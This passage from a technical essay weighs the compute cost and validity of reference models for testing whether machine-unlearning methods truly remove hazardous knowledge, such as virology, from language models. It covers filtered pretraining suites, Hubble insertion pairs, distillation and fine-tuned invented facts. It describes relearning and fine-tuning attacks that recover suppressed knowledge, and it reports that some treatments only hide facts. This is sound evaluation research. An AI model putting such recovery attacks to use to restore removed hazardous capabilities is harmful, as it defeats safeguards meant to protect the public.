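The operation count understates how much hardware time filtering takes, though. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the chip-hours used for training. At the speed the chips reached in training, the filter's operations would have taken only about 130 chip-hours. The chips were probably idle for much of the run, because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and the classifier is too small to keep a large chip busy. Anyone renting the chips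 by the hour would pay for the idle time too.

A larger model makes the total much higher. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how language models memorize text, gives 15 trillion tokens as the training data for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open models. For the version with 70 billion weights, the rule gives $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations, about 280 times as many as for a *Deep Ignorance* model. At the same efficiency and price, a reference would take more than 4 million H100-hours and cost about $30 million. For the many newer models that use only some of their weights for each token, $P$ counts only the weights used. A hypothetical model that uses 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would also need $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations.

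A tester would need at least two or three reference models, each with its own pretraining run, to find out how much relearning time varies by chance.

### A new reference for each topic and each model

A reference model lacks only the knowledge that its filter removed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* didn't cover cybersecurity, so the filtered models can't show whether a treatment removed knowledge of hacking. Testing a new topic requires new labeled documents, a new filter and usually another full pretraining run.

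A developer could save money by training one reference model with several topics left out. This risks filtering out too much, although Shilov and colleagues' strict Wikipedia filter barely slowed relearning. Topics with less in common, such as virology and hacking, should be even safer to combine. Nobody has tested a combined reference at a larger scale. Selective gradient masking could in principle produce both models of a pair in one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without, but developers would first need to check the masked model against one trained on filtered data.

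Each model needs its own matched reference too. Outside testers usually can't build one at any price, because developers seldom publish the data.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". When retraining is infeasible, it recommends using the strongest reasonable proxy and stating which one was used. The strongest proxy depends on the claim. A tester needs a reference matched to a particular commercial model to show that the model no longer has some knowledge, but can show that an unlearning method works in general by applying it to any model that already has a reference.

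### Public pairs of models

The *Deep Ignorance* suite is the best shared resource for testing methods on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning attack took about 34 chip-hours. Running it four times on a defended model and four times on a filtered one would take about 270 chip-hours, less than 2% of what it takes to pretrain one model.

A failure on this suite is more informative than a success. A method that leaves hidden knowledge in a model that answers only 36% of the fill-in questions is unlikely to do better on one that knows far more biology. A method that succeeds may do so because the model had little knowledge to remove. Rathi and Radford also found that the gap between RMU and filtering widened as models grew, so success at 6.9 billion weights doesn't guarantee success at 70 billion.

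Wei and colleagues built their pairs by inserting known text into one model's data rather than removing a topic from it. Their Hubble models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they trained a standard model on ordinary web text and a perturbed model on nearly the same text with additions, including book passages, biographies and test questions. The additions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted text, so the standard models should have seen very little of it.

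This avoids most of the problems with filters, because nobody has to decide which documents are about a topic. It also lets one standard model serve as the reference for many different deletions. To check that the insertions didn't affect one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one type of inserted text. Each behaved like the combined model on the type of text inserted into its training data.

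Hubble also offers a baseline inside a single model. Wei and colleagues chose at random how often each text would appear in training, from never to 256 times, so the biographies that never appeared are otherwise like the rest. After unlearning, a tester could train the model on some of the unlearned biographies and some that were never in its training data, and compare how long it takes to learn each group. General damage from unlearning would slow the learning of both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison, but an obstacle to relearning only the unlearned biographies would.

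Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, including RMU and circuit breaking, on the largest perturbed model. They wanted the model to match the standard model on the texts to be forgotten and stay unchanged on everything else. No method achieved this, and all three also damaged the model's performance on similar texts it was supposed to keep. These tests measured the models' outputs before any relearning, so how much hidden knowledge remained is still unknown.

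Hubble's weakness is that much of what its perturbed models learned was probably rote. Training on test questions rarely helped them answer new questions of the same kind, and on one task, training on questions in one format made them worse at the same questions in another. Models learn virology differently, from thousands of documents that describe related facts in different words. Wei and colleagues also released models trained on paraphrased biographies and test questions, which is closer to that kind of training. With many repetitions, the larger paraphrase model was better than the original at supplying personal details when given only a name. The paraphrase models are probably the better starting point for a tester who cares about facts, although they were trained on only 100 billion tokens.

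### Small models and what carries over

Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion weights and was trained on about 20 tokens per weight. By the rule above, training it took about $3.9\times10^{20}$ operations, so the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* model could train nearly 60 models like it. A tester can therefore train several references of this size and use them to measure chance variation, which neither public suite provides a way to do.

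But small models know too little for many tests. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exams for the scores to show whether filtering had worked. When they trained on a general web collection instead of educational pages, even models with 1.8 billion weights did poorly. Tests at this scale therefore rely mostly on loss, which falls whether a model learns medicine or only the style of medical papers.

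At every size tested so far, models treated after training have relearned the targeted knowledge faster than filtered models. The treatment was RMU at 254 million and 1.8 billion weights, and circuit breaking at 6.9 billion. A small experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about which of two very different approaches leaves more knowledge in the model.

The size of an effect is much harder to extrapolate. In *DETER*, the relearning ratio $\rho$ of the suppressed models rose from about 3 to about 20 as the number of weights $P$ rose from 113 million to 1.03 billion. Fitting a power law, $\rho\propto P^{\,b}$, to the smallest and largest models gives $b\approx0.86$ and predicts a ratio of about 760 at 70 billion weights. Fitting it to the two largest gives $b\approx0.60$ and predicts about 260. The predictions differ by a factor of three, and the data give no evidence that a power law would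 hold over another 70-fold increase in size.

Experiments differ on whether relearning gets harder or easier as filtered models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered protein models took more training to restore their performance. In *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens, and Rathi and Radford's needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The three experiments used different data and measures, so their results don't contradict one another outright, but they give no common rule for predicting how long a 70-billion-weight reference would take to relearn.

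A small model can also misrepresent the effect of leakage. In the Hubble experiments, the 8-billion-weight models memorized text after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-weight ones, but the same number of repetitions had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training than in 100 billion. These results suggest that documents missed by a filter matter more in larger models and less in larger datasets. Commercial models have more weights and more training data, and the number of missed documents normally grows with the dataset, so it isn't clear whether leakage would matter more or less in them.

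Larger experiments could settle much of this, but researchers say they lack the compute. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues kept each training run short to save compute for more filtering experiments. Wei and colleagues chose model sizes that academic researchers could handle, and they acknowledge a significant gap from commercial models. Their project still used 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip, under a public research grant with support from Nvidia.

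If researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of 7, 14, 28 and 56 billion weights, with the number of tokens growing in proportion, each doubling in size would multiply the compute by four. The four filtered models would take $1+4+16+64=85$ times the compute of one *Deep Ignorance* model, and all eight models would take 170 times. At $110,000 for each *Deep Ignorance* model's worth of compute, they would cost roughly $19 million for a single topic with no repeats.

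### Filtering only the last stage

A developer with a checkpoint saved before the final stage of training could repeat only that stage, using filtered data. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, the final stage (annealing) used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so repeating it would take about 9% of the compute of a full training run.

For biology, filtering only the annealing data would almost certainly fail, because the model has nearly all the knowledge that the fill-in questions detect before annealing begins. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, the unfiltered model scored 36.1% on those questions before annealing and 36.3% afterward. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0%, but the strongly filtered model also gained about two points during annealing, so part of the rise may come from practice with the format. The suite has no model with unfiltered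 pretraining and filtered annealing, which would test the idea directly.

Hubble gives some reason to think that filtering the last stage of training might work if the stage were long enough. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights in which the inserted text appeared only during part of the run. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized it. But such a model may still relearn the text quickly, and these tests didn't include relearning. Biology also appears throughout web data, so an ordinary model would keep training on it until the filter started.

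The method is sound when the target knowledge first appears in the last stage of training, such as when a developer adds a collection of specialist papers at the end. The checkpoint from just before that stage has never been trained on the papers, so continuing its training without them gives a proper reference. The result may not apply to knowledge learned earlier, because text inserted in the last quarter of Hubble's training was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run.

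### Distilling into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues trained new models from random weights to copy a model that had unlearned a topic. A developer could use such a copy as a reference without filtering any data, but this would save little or no computation. A full-length copy takes about a third more computation than ordinary pretraining because the model being copied must also run, and UNDO, the partial version, needed 60% to 80% of the steps of retraining.

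A distilled student also isn't independent of the treatment being tested, because it learns any virology that the treated model's outputs still reveal. If they do reveal some, both models will relearn quickly, and the ratio will be close to 1 even though both still contain that knowledge.

The comparison does have one good use, which is to detect differences that don't show in the models' outputs. The student starts with nearly the same outputs as the treated model, so if the treated model relearns much faster, its old weights must hold something hidden, or at least something that makes relearning easier.

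### Facts added by fine-tuning

A reference model takes the least compute to produce when the knowledge to be removed is a set of invented facts. The tester fine-tunes an existing model on the facts, applies the unlearning method, and compares the result with a copy that never trained on them. Both models share the same pretraining, and the fine-tuning takes a negligible fraction of the compute used for pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU, MUSE and a similar benchmark for models that handle images all test only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning.

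But fine-tuned facts seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining brought back most of the pretraining facts after every treatment, but almost none of the invented birthdays after gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A developer who tested those two treatments only on the birthdays would have concluded that they removed information, even though they mostly hid the facts learned in pretraining.

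Their evidence has limits. Recovery on the birthdays was still high after RMU, so not every method removes fine-tuned facts easily. They also tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and it differed from the other datasets in more than its origin. The birthdays were random, so practice with the questions could help very little, but on the other datasets practice may have raised scores without recovering any facts, which would exaggerate the difference.

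*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, using two models that answer questions about pictures. It compares real faces and landmarks that the models already recognized with invented ones that they learned through fine-tuning. Under NPO with the same settings, performance on the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly.

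This measures how fast a treatment suppresses knowledge rather than whether the knowledge can come back. Using identical settings may also have favored one kind of knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, Chew and colleagues show that changing the learning rate can reverse a comparison, with RMU clearly beating another method at 0.00001 but losing to it at 0.00005. Still, their result and Deeb and Roger's support the same conclusion, although they measured different things in different kinds of model.

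Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. For fine-tuned knowledge, there is always a solution with no side effects, because the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge no such earlier model exists. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss of performance on other subjects is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

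Here $\gamma$ is the required drop in the score on the target. $K$ appears to limit how much that score can change per unit of distance the weights move, so the weights have to move at least $\gamma/K$. $\mu$ describes how sharply performance on other subjects falls as the weights move away, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for the original model not being quite optimal. The bound is positive only if $\gamma$ is greater than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$.

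The proof explains why removal might be harder, but it only holds if $\mu$ is positive. If moving the weights in some direction could change the target score without affecting other subjects, no positive $\mu$ would describe the model and the bound wouldn't apply. A model with billions of weights may well have such directions, and methods such as CIR search for them.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, raises two further problems. Models often forget earlier material when they train on something new, so a recently added fact may fade during an unlearning run even if the method doesn't target it. Fine-tuning on a small invented dataset can also damage a model's general performance before unlearning begins, which makes the method's own damage hard to measure. A tester can check for the first problem by training a copy of the fine-tuned model on only the retained data,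 for as many steps as the unlearning takes.

Invented facts are therefore useful for ruling out methods. If the facts return much faster than a never-trained copy learns them, the method has failed an easy test. Otherwise, the tester still needs to try the method on knowledge from pretraining.

### Filtered models from commercial developers

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Each of their filtered models could in principle be a reference at full commercial scale, but these models rarely help because a tester also needs a second model that was trained on the removed text and matches the first in every other way. A company that filters its data to keep a hazardous topic out of an open model has little reason to train an unfiltered version, and a good reason not to publish that version's weights.

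Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents developers publish with a release, also often omit the compute spent on filtering and the amount of data removed. Without these details, a tester can't estimate whether the filter missed material it should have removed or removed too much.

A company that has trained both a filtered and an unfiltered model could compare them itself without releasing the unfiltered one. To make the result useful to others, it would need to publish the relearning curves, the share of text removed, what replaced it, and the filter's error rates on ordinary web pages. It could also let an outside institute run the attacks on its own computers.

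The table compares the main options. The unit of compute is the pretraining of one *Deep Ignorance* model.

| Option | Added compute | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reference matched to the model under test | About 1 at 6.9 billion weights; about 280 for Llama 3 70B | Whether that particular model still has the knowledge |
| *Deep Ignorance* suite | About 0.02 for a long relearning test | Whether a method removes hazardous biology from a 6.9-billion-weight model |
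| Hubble pairs | Fine-tuning only | Whether a method removes specific texts or personal facts learned in pretraining |
| New models of up to 1.8 billion weights | Up to 0.02 each | Which of two very different approaches leaves more behind, and how results vary by chance |
| Filtering only the last stage | About 0.09, given a saved checkpoint | Whether a method removes material that first appeared in that stage |
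| Distillation into fresh weights | About 1.3 for a full run | Whether the treated weights hold more than their outputs reveal |
| Invented facts added by fine-tuning | Far below 0.01 | That a method fails, if the facts return quickly |
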